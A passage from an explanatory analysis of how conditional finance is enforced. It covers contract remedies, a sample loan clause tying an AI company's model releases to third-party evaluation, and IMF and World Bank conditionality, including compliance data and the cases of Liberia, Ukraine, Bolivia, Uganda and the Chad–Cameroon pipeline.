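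The company would also have to act quickly once the pressure lifted. In *The Atlantic Baron*, an English case of 1978, a shipbuilder extracted a 10 percent price increase by threatening to break its contract. The judge found economic duress, but the buyer lost because it had accepted the ship and waited about eight months before claiming. A recipient that keeps its promise without protest until it finds other funding may likewise have given up its right to cancel.

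### Conditions on public grants

In the United States, the Constitution limits the conditions that the federal government can attach to money for the states. The Supreme Court approved a fairly mild condition in *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), under which states that allowed people under 21 to buy alcohol risked losing 5 percent of certain highway funds. For South Dakota, the potential loss was less than half a percent of the state budget.

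*NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012) involved a much larger sum. The Affordable Care Act expanded Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for poorer Americans, and a state that refused to join the expansion could lose all its existing Medicaid money as well as the new funds. That loss could exceed 10 percent of the state's budget. Chief Justice Roberts called the threat "a gun to the head", and seven of the nine justices found it unconstitutional. The Court still let the government withhold the new money from states that declined the expansion, but barred it from taking away the existing money.

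Roberts treated the expansion as a new programme, so in his view Congress was using money the states already relied on to force them into something else. The states were in a similar position to Loral, whose supplier held back deliveries under an existing contract to win a new order. Justice Ginsburg, dissenting on this point, saw a single programme that Congress had always been free to change. She noted that Congress could have repealed Medicaid and enacted a larger version, leaving the states with no old grant to lose.

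The Court did not say where between half a percent and 10 percent persuasion becomes coercion. Its reasoning also rests on the states' position in the American constitution, so a company or a foreign government cannot rely on it. By contrast, the EU's top court in 2022 upheld a regulation that lets the EU withhold funds over breaches of the rule of law, rejecting a challenge by Hungary and Poland.

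### What a court can order

A provider that sues over a valid promise and wins may still recover little. The usual remedy for breach is damages, which put the injured party where performance would have put it. A lender whose borrower repays on schedule, like Arven's bank, may have almost no loss to prove. If the borrower broke a promise to test its products, any harm falls on people outside the contract. The parties can agree in advance on a sum payable for breach. English courts will enforce it unless it is out of all proportion to the provider's legitimate interest in performance, while American courts generally ask whether it was a reasonable estimate of the loss.

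A lender can usually apply pressure faster by using its right to demand early repayment. How much pressure this creates depends on whether the borrower can get another loan, and on what terms. If a company owes $200 million and another lender will replace the loan at an interest rate one percentage point higher, the demand costs the company an extra $2 million a year. If nobody will replace the loan, the demand may bankrupt the company and the lender may lose its money, so the lender may hesitate to make it.

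The provider may instead ask for specific performance, an order to do what the contract requires. Courts often refuse to order someone to carry on an activity. In *Co-operative Insurance v Argyll* (1997), a supermarket chain had promised to keep a shop in Sheffield open for a 35-year lease but closed it with 19 years left. The House of Lords refused to order it to reopen. Lord Hoffmann objected that the court might have to rule repeatedly on whether the chain was running the shop properly, and that the order could cost the chain far more than its breach had cost the landlord. He was more willing to order a defined result, such as a completed building. Courts also find it easier to forbid an act than to supervise one, so they are more likely to order compliance with a promise not to release a product without a test report than with a promise to run a good testing department.

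Normally, only the parties to a contract can sue on it. English law has allowed outsiders to sue since 1999 if the contract gives them that right or is meant to benefit them, and American law makes a similar exception for intended beneficiaries. Agreements with governments are harder for outsiders to enforce. In *Astra v. Santa Clara County* (2011), the US Supreme Court barred a county from suing drug makers for overcharging its clinics, although the companies had signed price agreements with the federal government for the benefit of such clinics. A donor's right to sue can be just as uncertain, a difficulty in Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI over its founding promises.

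Time also limits these rights. In England and New York, a claim for breach of an ordinary contract generally expires six years after the breach. Repayment matters more for conditional finance, because promises in a loan agreement usually end when the borrower repays. Unless the contract provides otherwise, a borrower can therefore end its commitments early by refinancing with a new lender.

### Writing a promise that a court can apply

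If an AI company promises in a loan agreement, "We will develop AI safely," a judge would have trouble finding a breach. It is unclear whether "develop" includes training a model, using it inside the company or selling it. The clause also contains no measure of safety and appoints nobody to apply one. The company could point to its safety staff and published policies, and a court might well conclude that the promise was too uncertain to enforce.

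A version that a court could apply might read:

> 1. The Company shall not give anyone outside the Company access to a Covered Model until 14 days after it sends the Lender a written report from the Evaluator showing that the model passed every test in Schedule 1.
> 2. A Covered Model is any AI model the Company trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The Evaluator is the organisation named in Schedule 2.
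> 3. If the Company breaches clause 1, it shall pay the Lender $20 million for each model, and the Lender may cancel any unpaid part of the loan and demand repayment within 90 days. The Lender may also ask a court to stop the release.
> 4. Clauses 1 to 3 continue for five years after the Company repays the loan. The charity named in Schedule 2 may enforce clause 1.

The judge now only has to decide whether the company gave outsiders access, whether the model was above the threshold, and whether the report arrived on time with the right results. A court order is more likely because clause 1 forbids an act. The lender can claim the agreed sum without proving a loss, though it would have to defend the size of the sum. After repayment, the lender has no loan to cancel or recall, so its only remedies are the agreed sum and the court order. The charity can act if the lender no longer wants to.

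Precise targets can mislead, a problem the IMF has faced for decades. Polak described two ways this happens. A country may stay under its credit ceiling while its payments deficit grows out of control, and the IMF has to keep paying. Or it may break the ceiling while its deficit stays manageable, and the money stops anyway. Similarly, a dangerous model could pass every test in Schedule 1, and a harmless one could fail because a test was badly designed.

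The IMF reduces the problem by reviewing its targets during the programme. A contract could not do the same by requiring the parties to agree on new tests each year, because English courts generally refuse to enforce an agreement to agree. It could instead give the evaluator the power to update Schedule 1 under a set procedure. That would keep the tests current, but it would also give an outsider control over the company's product releases, so the company would probably bargain hard over who the evaluator was and how strict the first tests would be. Gold expected governments to react similarly if the IMF made their letters of intent binding.

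## How the IMF and World Bank police conditions, and how often borrowers comply

The IMF's conditions are not contracts, so it enforces them by deciding every few months whether to make the next payment. These decisions involve considerable judgement, as a recent one about Liberia shows.

### One loan, step by step

In September 2024 the IMF approved a loan of about $210 million to Liberia under its Extended Credit Facility, which lends to poor countries on cheap terms. *Unimplementable by design* (Reinsberg, Kentikelenis and Stubbs, 2018) describes how such a loan is arranged. The IMF department covering the country drafts a programme and sends it to other departments for comment. Management clears the draft and chooses the prior actions, and staff then visit the country to negotiate the letter of intent. Once the government has completed the prior actions and the Board has approved the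 loan, the IMF pays the first tranche.

Each later tranche depends on a review, in which staff compare the government's record with its conditions. A programme can include indicative targets as well as performance criteria. Both are numerical, but a government needs a waiver only for missing a performance criterion. Until 2009, structural conditions, which require reforms, could also be performance criteria (Kincaid 2018, *Structural Conditionality in IMF-Supported Programs*), but a government that misses a reform deadline no longer needs a waiver.

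Liberia's government missed two of its five indicative targets for December 2025, according to allAfrica's *Liberia* (2026), which summarises the IMF's report on the fourth review. The missed targets concerned the share of public wages paid in Liberian dollars and new unpaid bills. The government also missed the original deadline for all six of its structural benchmarks. It completed three of those reforms late and a fourth as a prior action, which means that the IMF held up the review until the reform was in place. It had not completed the other two, which included changes to the tax code for a new value added tax.

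The IMF nevertheless described the programme's overall performance as broadly satisfactory. The IMF (2026) completed the review on 28 September 2026, which released about $26 million. It released about $24 million more that day from a separate facility for long-term risks such as climate change.

Liberia needed no waiver for its late reforms, but other countries do, often when their programmes are going well. In 2026 Ecuador requested waivers for missed performance criteria at its fifth review, although the IMF's *Ecuador* (2026) describes growth above expectations and record reserves. Papua New Guinea requested one at its sixth review, although the IMF's *Papua New Guinea* (2026) describes steady implementation of the country's own reform agenda. Waivers like these fit the IMF's rule that a waived miss must not endanger the programme.

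If IMF staff think a missed condition is too serious to waive, they usually do not send the review to the Board. The government does not receive the scheduled payment, and the programme is interrupted. The government and the IMF can then agree on steps to restart it. If they cannot agree, the IMF keeps the remaining money.

The World Bank now relies more on paying governments after they carry out reforms. Its adjustment loans of the 1980s and 1990s usually came in two or three tranches, with some reforms due between payments. Since 2004 most of its loans for policy reform, renamed development policy loans, have paid out in a single tranche once the government has completed a list of prior actions, so there are no missed conditions to waive.

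### What the compliance rates count

Liberia missed the deadline for all six of its reform conditions but eventually completed four, so an evaluator could say it met none of them or four. Published compliance rates differ partly because evaluators treat late completion differently.

One of the lowest compliance figures comes from the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, which assesses the IMF's work independently of its management. Its 2007 study of programmes approved between 1995 and 2004 found that governments met about half of their structural conditions on time, compared with about 85 percent of their macroeconomic conditions. They carried out another quarter of the structural conditions late or only in part (IMF Independent Evaluation Office, 2008).

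Many of these conditions required very little. Kincaid recounts that the evaluators graded 1,306 structural conditions from 43 programmes by depth, meaning how much lasting change each would bring. Preparing or announcing a plan had little or no depth. Changing a controlled price had limited depth because the effect might not last. Privatisation and civil service reform had high depth, but fewer than 5 percent of the conditions were in this category. Compliance was also only weakly linked to later reform in the same sector, so a government could build a good compliance record by publishing plans it never carried out.

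The IMF's *2018 Review of Program Design and Conditionality* (2019) gives much higher figures. In the 133 programmes it examined, which were running between September 2011 and the end of 2017, governments met about 90 percent of quantitative performance criteria and about 80 percent of structural conditions. But the 80 percent includes reforms completed late. The 2007 study's figure rises to about 75 percent if late and partial reforms are counted, so most of the apparent improvement comes from counting differently.

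Both 2018 figures are also too high, as a footnote in the review explains. The IMF's database records compliance when a programme review is completed, so it leaves out the missed reviews of programmes that collapse. Suppose ten countries each accept ten conditions. Eight stay on track and meet nine conditions each, while two drop out after meeting two each. The true rate is 76 percent, but a database without the dropouts shows 72 conditions met out of 80, or 90 percent. The bias was probably growing, because the 2018 review found that more programmes were going off track than in the previous decade.

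Waivers are another measure of compliance. Reinsberg and colleagues coded IMF documents on programmes from 1980 to 2009 to measure the share of binding conditions that the Board had waived. For stabilisation conditions, such as limits on deficits and credit, the share stayed below about 5 percent for most of the period. For structural conditions, it rose from about 5 percent in the mid-1980s to about 30 percent in the mid-2000s. These figures miss the worst failures, since a programme that stops without a waiver adds nothing to the count. They also include some reforms that governments completed late or in part.

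The same researchers counted a programme as interrupted if a review was more than 90 days late for a stand-by arrangement, more than 180 days late for a longer programme, or never completed. Of 668 programmes, 414 had at least one interruption, and 225 of those never resumed. Some delays had causes other than broken promises, such as a change of government.

| Source | Programmes | Measure | Result |
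|---|---|---|---|
| IMF's Independent Evaluation Office | Approved 1995–2004 | Structural conditions met on time | About 50% |
| IMF's Independent Evaluation Office | Approved 1995–2004 | Macroeconomic conditions met | About 85% |
| IMF | 133 running in 2011–2017 | Quantitative performance criteria met | About 90% |
| IMF | 133 running in 2011–2017 | Structural conditions met, including late | About 80% |
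| Reinsberg and colleagues | 668 from 1980–2009 | Programmes interrupted at least once | 62% |
| Reinsberg and colleagues | 668 from 1980–2009 | Programmes that never resumed | 34% |

Governments can meet most of their conditions and still have most of their programmes interrupted, because one serious miss is enough to stop payment. If a government has a 90 percent chance of meeting each of five performance criteria, and the chances are independent, it will meet all five 59 percent of the time and need at least one waiver at about two reviews in five.

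The IMF has since reviewed its conditions again, holding a public consultation from March to May 2026 that drew 83 responses. The IMF (2026) listed realistic adjustment, programme design under uncertainty and countries that repeatedly need its money among the main themes, but not compliance, which depends on all three. The Board concluded the review in September 2026. In response, Oxfam's statement *The IMF is "taking another step back towards the dark era"* (2026) criticises the IMF for favouring "frontloaded" budget cuts, meaning large cuts early in a programme, but welcomes the Board's recognition that programmes should take account of who bears the costs.

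Frontloading helps a lender that worries about enforcement, because the government makes its hardest cuts while the lender still holds most of the money. But the first targets may be too ambitious. The 2018 review found that programmes tended to do worse when growth fell short of the IMF's forecasts, and that the forecasts were usually too optimistic.

### Ownership or design

Researchers disagree about why programmes fail, and one group blames domestic politics. In *Aid and the Political Economy of Policy Change* (1998), the development economist Tony Killick reviewed 21 borrowing countries and concluded that conditions rarely made governments adopt policies they did not want. He found that governments reformed when they saw the reform as their own, and that donors seldom punished those that did not reform.

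Dollar and Svensson (2000), in *What Explains the Success or Failure of Structural Adjustment Programmes?*, examined 272 reform programmes that the World Bank had supported. They used the Bank's own evaluations to classify each as a success or a failure, and roughly a third had failed. A few political factors, such as whether the government was elected and how long it had been in power, predicted the result correctly about three-quarters of the time. The number of conditions and the staff time that the Bank spent on a loan made no detectable difference. Dollar and Svensson concluded that the Bank should look for governments that already want to reform, because it cannot create them.

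In a study of 170 IMF programmes approved between 1992 and 1998, IMF researchers Ivanova and colleagues (2001) similarly found that powerful special interests, political instability and weak bureaucracies made failure more likely. The number of conditions made little difference.

Reinsberg, Stubbs and Kentikelenis argue that the IMF writes programmes that governments cannot carry out, partly because each department adds conditions in its own field and takes credit for them, while none bears the full consequences of overloading the government. Kincaid reports that the IMF also faced requests from donors, the World Bank and the EU, which wanted to use its conditions to monitor their own programmes.

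Among programmes from 1980 to 2009, those with more binding conditions had a larger share of them waived, and the relationship was stronger for structural conditions. Political instability and bureaucratic quality, which Ivanova and colleagues had found to matter, had no robust effect. *Compliance, defiance, and the dependency trap*, a later study by Reinsberg, Stubbs and Kentikelenis, extended the data to 763 programmes up to 2015, of which 512 were interrupted and 291 never resumed. Going from no structural conditions in the first year to 43, the highest number in the data, raised the estimated chance of interruption from 40.4 to 88.8 percent.

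That works out at about 1.1 percentage points per condition, which matches the figure in Reinsberg and Stubbs's summary of their work. They report that programmes typically include 22 such conditions, which on a straight-line estimate would raise the chance of interruption from about 40 to 65 percent. Conditions to privatise state companies, free prices or overhaul the public sector caused the most trouble. These reforms hurt groups that can resist them, such as protected firms and civil servants, and the civil servants may also be responsible for carrying them out. A government can choose the least painful way to meet a deficit target, but it cannot privatise a railway without confronting its workers.

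The authors add that structural reforms are hard to reverse, which may make governments more reluctant to start them. A government can reverse a spending cut in its next budget, but taking back a privatised company may mean years in court. During a loan, governments may therefore be least likely to meet the conditions that would be durable once it ends.

The IMF often interprets its own data in a way that favours the ownership explanation. In its 2018 review, it used programme completion as a proxy for ownership and suggested that the rise in abandoned programmes might point to weaker ownership. But a government that fully supports a programme may still fail to complete it if it contains too many reforms for officials to handle. Using completion to measure ownership therefore assumes that programmes fail because of weak ownership rather than too many reforms, which is the point in dispute.

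### The selection problem

Countries turn to the IMF because they are in trouble, so it is hard to tell what effect its programmes have. Suppose oil prices collapse and an oil exporter borrows from the IMF, while a neighbour that imports oil does not need to. A year later the exporter's economy has shrunk and it has missed half its targets. If we compared the two countries, we would wrongly blame the IMF for damage caused by the fall in oil prices.

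The simplest remedy is to compare Arven with countries that had similar debts, reserves and growth before the crisis. This works only for differences that appear in the data, which usually don't include political will.

Another approach is to model the decision to borrow. Przeworski and Vreeland (2000), in *The effect of IMF programs on economic growth*, estimated what made countries enter and stay in programmes, then adjusted their comparison of growth rates for unrecorded traits that affected both borrowing and growth. After this adjustment, programmes still appeared to reduce annual growth by about 1.5 percentage points while they lasted. This estimate depends on whether the model of borrowing is right, which nobody can check directly.

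More recent studies use an instrument, which is something that makes countries borrow but has no other effect on the outcome. One instrument is based on changes in how much money the IMF has available to lend. When it has more, countries that have often borrowed before are especially likely to get a new loan. These extra loans resemble an experiment if nothing else makes those countries diverge from the rest in the same years. That condition is hard to meet because the IMF's finances also change with the world economy, which may affect its regular borrowers differently.

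Studies of programme design have the same problem, even if they look only at countries that borrowed, because the IMF does not assign conditions at random. If staff write longer lists of conditions for governments they distrust, those governments will fail more often, and the length of the list will look like the cause. Reinsberg and colleagues control for a country's initial economic position, the features of its loan and unexpected shocks, but they cannot fully control for what IMF staff privately think of a finance minister. Their estimate of 1.1 points per condition may therefore be too high.

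The opposite bias could affect the World Bank study. If the Bank gives more staff time to its most difficult borrowers, and that time helps, the borrowers' difficulty may offset the benefit and make the staff time look useless. Dollar and Svensson tried to correct for this by using variables that influenced how much staff time a loan received but not whether it would succeed, and they still found no benefit.

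A long list of conditions can also reflect a government's own support for reform. Kincaid notes that some governments asked the IMF for particular conditions to help them push reforms through at home. Such cases would make long lists look less harmful than they are.

Between 2010 and 2017, IMF programmes averaged six structural conditions per completed review, about a third fewer than between 2003 and 2007, and none of the reforms was a performance criterion any more. Kincaid found that compliance rose only modestly, and more programmes went off track. The weak world economy may have hidden some of the benefit, but the result suggests that long lists were not the main cause of failure, and that shorter lists alone will not fix programmes that governments do not want.

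In the inequality from Arven's audit office, each extra condition adds to c, the cost of keeping the promise, while ownership provides w, which offsets c. A government with a large w can manage a long list of conditions, but one with no w may reject even a short list. The design studies are useful to the IMF even if ownership matters more, because the IMF can shorten its lists but has much less influence over w.

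### Why lenders pay anyway

Governments also miss conditions because they expect the lender to pay regardless, partly because of staff incentives at the lender. In 1992 an internal World Bank review, the Wapenhans report, criticised an "approval culture" in which staff gained more from getting new loans approved than from making old ones work. The share of Bank projects with major problems had risen from 11 percent in 1981 to 20 percent in 1991. The review mainly covered investment projects, but Svensson's data on adjustment programmes support the same conclusion.

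A lender may also keep paying to protect what it has already lent. In August 2023 the IMF paid Argentina about $7.5 billion although the government had missed its main end-June targets. Argentina already owed the IMF more than $40 billion, and the programme was largely meant to help it repay a loan from 2018. It had just used Chinese currency and a loan from Qatar to make payments due to the IMF. Withholding the money would have risked a default on the IMF's largest loan.

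Stopping a programme can also make a crisis worse. Reinsberg and colleagues found that interruptions lowered countries' credit ratings among institutional investors by up to 1.77 points, about a quarter of the typical spread between countries. In a smaller sample of 30 emerging economies, the interest premium on their bonds rose immediately. One earlier study found that foreign investors bought fewer of a country's securities after a suspension, but another found no significant change in capital flows. If the effect is real, it gives governments another reason to comply, but it also gives the IMF a reason to be lenient, because a country that loses its other lenders will need more help.

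Many such countries return for another programme. Borrowers in the data averaged six programmes over 35 years, and Kenya, Malawi, Mauritania and Senegal had 13 each. The IMF regains its leverage when a country returns, but the country has learned that a failed programme does not prevent it from getting another.

Politically important borrowers face weaker enforcement. In *The Political Economy of IMF Lending in Africa*, Randall Stone (2004) studied 53 African countries from 1990 to 2000 and found that, after countries broke their conditions, the IMF suspended those with influential patrons for less time. American aid and close ties to a former colonial power both predicted more lenient enforcement. Stone argued that the IMF's threats failed in Africa because its most powerful members intervened to stop it from carrying them out.

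Christopher Kilby (2009), in *The political economy of conditionality*, found something similar at the World Bank, using data on payments from adjustment loans to 97 countries. The Bank paid more slowly when a country's economic policies and results were poor, as it should if it was enforcing its conditions, but only if the country did not side with the United States in important votes at the United Nations. For countries that did, performance made little difference to the speed of payment. This is stronger evidence of favouritism than faster payment to allies alone, which might occur because allies reform more.

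Later research broadly supports this. The Boston University Global Development Policy Center's *Toward More Effective IMF Programs* (2026) summarises a review of 21 recent academic studies, along with the IMF's own research, and concludes that countries aligned with Western shareholders are more likely to get IMF loans with less stringent conditions. An ally can therefore benefit from both easier conditions and weaker punishment for breaking them. A study that looks only at compliance would miss the easier conditions and might mistake their effect for good behaviour.

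Lenders also enforce some conditions more strictly than others. *The IMF Review of Conditionality* (Bretton Woods Project, 2026) reports that critics at a public discussion in April 2026 complained that the IMF requires subsidy cuts for payment but lets governments miss minimum levels of social spending. One panellist, who had studied three years of programmes since the pandemic, said most of these minimums were indicative targets. A government short of money will probably cut spending where missing a target carries no penalty.

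Kenya shows how a government can profit from a lenient lender. In 1997 the economist Paul Collier wrote that Kenya had sold the same agricultural reform to the World Bank four times in 15 years, and had reversed it each time after receiving the money. The reform was meant to loosen the state's control over the grain trade. The Bank could have refused to fund it again after the first or second reversal. But a new loan let its staff start again with new promises, and Kenya had good reason to leave the reform undone so that it could be paid for it again.

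Collier, Guillaumont and colleagues (1997), in *Redesigning Conditionality*, attributed this problem to donors paying for policy changes. A government that frees its grain market and then reverses the reform can offer it again for more aid, while one that keeps the reform cannot. They proposed that donors instead give more aid to governments that already have good policies. Under that rule, reversing a reform would reduce Kenya's aid. Kenya did free its maize trade at the end of 1993, two years after donors froze much of their general aid over corruption and political repression.

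### Ukraine's nine days

Outside pressure can work quickly. On 22 July 2025 Ukraine's parliament passed a law that gave the prosecutor general, whom the president nominates, power over the country's two main anti-corruption agencies. Ukraine had created the agencies, one to investigate senior officials and the other to prosecute them, a decade earlier under pressure from the IMF and the EU. The investigators had recently named a deputy prime minister as a suspect. President Volodymyr Zelensky signed the law the same day it passed.

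Protests began in Kyiv that evening and spread to other cities. They were the largest since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. European leaders demanded an explanation and warned that the agencies' independence was essential to Ukraine's bid to join the EU. Zelensky promised a new bill on 23 July and sent it to parliament the next day. On 25 July the European Commission said it would withhold about €1.5 billion of a €4.5 billion tranche. Parliament restored the agencies' independence on 31 July, nine days after removing it, with 331 votes in favour.

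The withheld €1.5 billion is unlikely to have prompted the new bill, because Zelensky had already sent it to parliament when the Commission announced the cut. The Commission also made the cut for a reason other than the law of 22 July, which was not among the 16 reforms the tranche depended on. Ukraine had completed 13 of those reforms, and the three it had missed included appointing more judges to its anti-corruption court and overhauling the agency that manages seized assets.

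Ukraine had much more to lose than that tranche. The EU had promised it up to €50 billion in grants and loans between 2024 and 2027, foreign money paid for most of its non-war spending, and it had no comparable alternative. The EU could also make smaller threats believable, because its agreement with Ukraine assigns a sum to each reform. It can withhold the sum for a missed reform and pay the rest, whereas a lender that can only stop all payments may be unwilling to do so.

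The protests probably mattered at least as much. They started before any official in Brussels had announced a financial penalty, and they made the law politically damaging for members of parliament who would never deal with the Commission. The same government missed the deadline for the three reforms when it faced a loss of €1.5 billion but no street protests. The comparison is imperfect because appointing judges takes much longer than repealing a week-old law.

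Georgia, by contrast, resisted EU pressure. In May 2024 its parliament passed a law requiring many foreign-funded organisations to register as serving the interests of a foreign power, despite weeks of very large protests. The EU halted Georgia's progress towards membership and froze €30 million in military aid, but the government kept the law. Georgia depended far less on European money than Ukraine did, and its leaders seemed less interested in joining the EU. Both countries faced protests and EU disapproval, so the difference may lie in how much each government stood to lose.

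The Ukrainian agencies kept working, and in November 2025 investigators exposed an alleged kickback scheme worth about $100 million at the state nuclear power company. The suspects included a former business partner of Zelensky.

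## What happens when the recipient no longer needs the money

Ukraine restored its anti-corruption agencies while foreign money still paid for most of its non-war spending. Other recipients stop needing the provider's money because the crisis has passed, export prices have risen or another lender has appeared. A provider can also lose leverage over a policy while the recipient still needs money, by dropping the condition. The best statistical evidence concerns dropped conditions, so most of what we know about recipients that no longer need the money comes from individual cases.

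### Public pay under IMF programmes

Governments particularly dislike limits on public-sector pay or jobs, because civil servants tend to live in cities, where they can organise protests, and politicians use government jobs to reward supporters. Two political scientists read the documents for IMF loans made between 1980 and 2014 and recorded the years in which the IMF required a government to restrict its wage bill or payroll. Only about a quarter of programme years included such a condition. Nearly all programmes limited the budget as a whole, which let the government choose what to cut.

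The researchers compared each country's central government spending on employees before and after the IMF added a pay condition to its programme. This spending had a median of 6 percent of GDP. They included only countries that were borrowing from the IMF at the time, and adjusted for economic growth, income per person, level of democracy and events that affected every country in the same year.

In the year the IMF added the condition, this spending fell by about 0.6 percent of GDP, or roughly a tenth of the median wage bill. The cut did not last, and the combined effect over that year and later years was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

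In Bolivia, spending on public employees fell by 3.2 percent after the IMF added a condition on public-sector pay in 1996. The IMF removed the condition in 1999, and by 2002 the wage bill was almost back to its earlier level. Uganda agreed in 1993 to cut 65,000 civil service jobs but cut only 40,000. The IMF then made the target a performance criterion and raised it to 150,000 jobs in total, which Uganda met. In 1995 the IMF dropped the binding condition, and the wage bill grew by 37 percent within a year. This growth may have come from higher pay for the remaining staff rather than from rehiring.

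Bolivia borrowed from the IMF continuously from 1986 to 2006, so it still needed the money when it let its wage bill recover. In the inequality from Arven's audit office (c ≤ δpb), the value of the IMF's money, b, had not obviously changed for Bolivia, but the chance of punishment, p, had fallen to almost nothing for this particular promise. The researchers studied only countries with active programmes, so their results show that cuts fade once the IMF stops requiring them, but not what happens after a country leaves the IMF altogether.

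The study has the usual selection problem, since some governments may have asked for pay conditions as political cover for cuts they already wanted. The researchers found little sign of this. Right-wing governments, which usually favor such cuts more, were no more likely to receive the conditions, and left-wing governments received 56 percent of the loans with them. A government that wanted the cuts would also have had little reason to reverse them.

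In *Is Fiscal Adjustment More Durable When the IMF Is Involved?* (2004), Aleš Bulíř and Soojin Moon compared government budgets in 112 countries during the 1990s, some with IMF programmes and some without. They did not find that IMF involvement made budget improvements last longer. The comparison is hard to interpret because a government that cuts its deficit without the IMF has usually chosen to do so, which sets a high standard for governments that acted under pressure.

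### The Chad–Cameroon pipeline

The World Bank lost its leverage over Chad because Chad became rich. When the pipeline project began in 2000, Chad was one of the poorest countries in the world, with an income of about a dollar per person per day. The country is landlocked, so exporting oil from its south required a pipeline of more than 1,000 kilometres through Cameroon. A consortium led by ExxonMobil was willing to build it, but the companies and their banks insisted on a multilateral development lender as a partner.

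The World Bank and its private-sector arm provided $337.6 million for the Chad-Cameroon petroleum project, about 9 percent of its expected cost of $3.7 billion, according to *The World Bank Group Program of Support for the Chad-Cameroon Petroleum Development* (2009), a review by the Bank's own Independent Evaluation Group. The Bank's importance had little to do with the size of its loans. *Betting on oil*, an academic history of the project, describes the Bank as a gatekeeper that used its control over private investment to write limits on spending into Chadian law.

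Chad passed that law in 1999, before the Bank approved the loans. It put 10 percent of oil royalties and dividends into a Future Generations Fund. Of the remainder, 5 percent of royalties went to the oil-producing region, and 80 percent of royalties and 85 percent of dividends went to priority sectors such as health, education and transport. The government could spend the rest as it liked. The consortium was to pay Chad's money into an account in London, from which the Bank would collect its debt payments first. A committee that included civil society representatives had to approve the spending.

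The first warning came in August 2000, when Chad spent much of a $25 million bonus from the consortium on military equipment. The government replied that the agreement did not cover the bonus and that it had arranged the purchase earlier.

Oil exports began in October 2003, more than a year early. The planners had assumed a price of about $15 a barrel, but the average between 2004 and 2007 was $65. By the end of 2008 Chad had earned almost $4.4 billion from oil, 17 times the projection, even though the wells produced less than expected. The country's total annual revenue rose from about $112 million in 2000 to more than $2 billion in 2008.

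Higher revenue also made the promise more expensive, because the law set aside fixed percentages of oil income that the government could otherwise have spent. The planners had expected Chad to earn about $250 million directly from oil between 2005 and 2008, so the Future Generations Fund would have received roughly $6 million a year. In 2007 alone Chad earned about $1.2 billion, and the fund could have received up to $120 million.

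In early 2005 the government asked the Bank to let it amend the law, and the Bank refused. On 29 December parliament abolished the Future Generations Fund, released the $36 million in it to cover the budget deficit, and added security to the list of priority sectors. The Bank announced on 6 January that it would withhold new loans and grants, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *Bank freezes pipeline funds to Chad* (2006). The Bank also suspended payments on its existing projects and froze the government's withdrawals from the London account.

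The freeze cut Chad off from its own oil money, so it should have been the Bank's strongest sanction. But the government asked the consortium to stop paying into the account, and the consortium agreed after obtaining a waiver from the Bank and the European Investment Bank, another lender. One person the evaluators interviewed said "the revenue lockbox turned out to be made of tissue paper." Chad then threatened to halt oil exports. Paul Wolfowitz, the Bank's president, lifted the suspension in late April, three days before the government's deadline, according to Mekay (2006).

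Chad and the Bank signed a new agreement on 14 July 2006. Chad promised to spend 70 percent of its whole budget, not just its oil money, on priority sectors, which no longer included security. The Bank accepted the end of the Future Generations Fund. On paper, the Bank had obtained a bigger promise from a government that was now richer and needed the Bank less. According to GlobalCapital's *No oil on troubled waters*, non-governmental organisations objected that the deal did not repair the damage.

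Chad missed the new target in 2007, mainly because military spending rose sharply, and only 58 percent of its spending went to priority sectors. In March 2008 the Bank asked informally whether Chad would repay its pipeline-related loans early, and in August it asked directly. On 5 September Chad repaid $65.7 million, less than two weeks of its oil revenue that year, and the Bank's part in the revenue arrangements ended.

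Crisis Group, a research organisation that studies conflicts, gives a different account of Chad's exit, in which the Bank accepted repayment to avoid a long and uncertain dispute. Either way, Chad faced few consequences for leaving. The Bank resumed its aid programmes there in 2009, and the European Union, which had its own dispute with the government over oil sales, later accepted early repayment too.

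The table shows how each step changed the terms of the inequality.

| Date | Event | Change in the inequality |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | The Bank backs the pipeline | b is very large, because the companies will not build without the Bank |
| October 2003 | Oil exports begin | b falls, because the pipeline is already in the ground |
| 2004–2005 | Oil prices rise | c rises with the income the law sets aside, and the Bank's money matters less |
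| January 2006 | The Bank suspends loans and freezes the account | p rises to 1, and the freeze adds oil income to b |
| Early 2006 | The consortium stops paying into the account | b falls back to the value of the Bank's loans and aid |
| April 2006 | Chad threatens to halt exports and the Bank lifts the suspension | p falls sharply |
| July 2006 | Chad promises 70 percent of its budget | c rises again |
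| September 2008 | Chad repays | b from the pipeline loans falls to zero and the promise lapses |

*An Obsolescing Bargain in Chad* (Gould and Winters 2007; online 2017) explains the Bank's retreat as a case of Vernon's obsolescing bargain. The consortium had spent billions of dollars on wells and a pipeline that it could not move, so it had good reason to side with the government in its dispute with the Bank.

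Chad's government blamed its security problems instead. War broke out in neighbouring Darfur in 2003 and sent refugees across the border, and rebels attacked the capital in 2006 and 2008. Fear of being overthrown lowers a government's δ and makes it want to buy weapons. The timing counts only partly against this explanation, because the government asked to amend the law in early 2005, before the attacks on the capital but after the trouble in Darfur had begun.

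The law may also have been badly designed. The evaluators thought its fixed percentages were too rigid, split the budget into separate pieces and encouraged the government to spend quickly instead of well. A government that wanted to reduce poverty might reasonably have asked to change the law, but it would probably have replaced it with better controls. Chad's controls got worse. The share of contracts awarded without competition rose from a third in 2005 to almost half in 2008.

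The evaluators blamed weak government ownership. They noted that Chad fully carried out the provision that sent 5 percent of royalties to the oil-producing region, but abolished the Future Generations Fund, which it had reportedly opposed from the start. This suggests that the government kept the parts of the law it liked, though it may have kept the regional share because it cost little.

Ownership and lost leverage are compatible explanations. A government that never wanted the law would keep it only while it needed the Bank, and Chad's need ended when the oil money arrived. Nobody can establish how Chad would have behaved if the rebels had come while oil was still $15 a barrel. The government would have had the same reasons to buy weapons, but much more to lose by defying the Bank.

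The Bank's involvement still had some lasting effects. Between 2004 and 2007 the share of spending on priority sectors rose from 49 to 58 percent, and the evaluators thought it would probably have been lower without the Bank. They also concluded the companies would have built the pipeline anyway once prices rose, perhaps a year or two later, but with weaker environmental protection. Those protections held up better than the revenue law. They governed how the consortium built and ran the pipeline, and the Bank's private-sector arm had lent to the consortium and kept monitoring it after 2008.

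### Repaying early

A borrower can also escape the conditions on a loan without breaking any promise, by repaying early. In December 2005 Brazil and Argentina announced, within two days of each other, that they would repay everything they owed the IMF. Brazil paid about $15.5 billion, two years ahead of schedule, and Argentina paid about $9.8 billion. High export prices had built up both countries' dollar reserves.

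At the time, neither country was receiving IMF loan instalments that depended on meeting conditions. Brazil had let its last programme expire in March 2005, and Argentina's had stalled in 2004. The IMF's remaining leverage was the chance that either country would soon need to ask for more time to pay, and repayment ended that.

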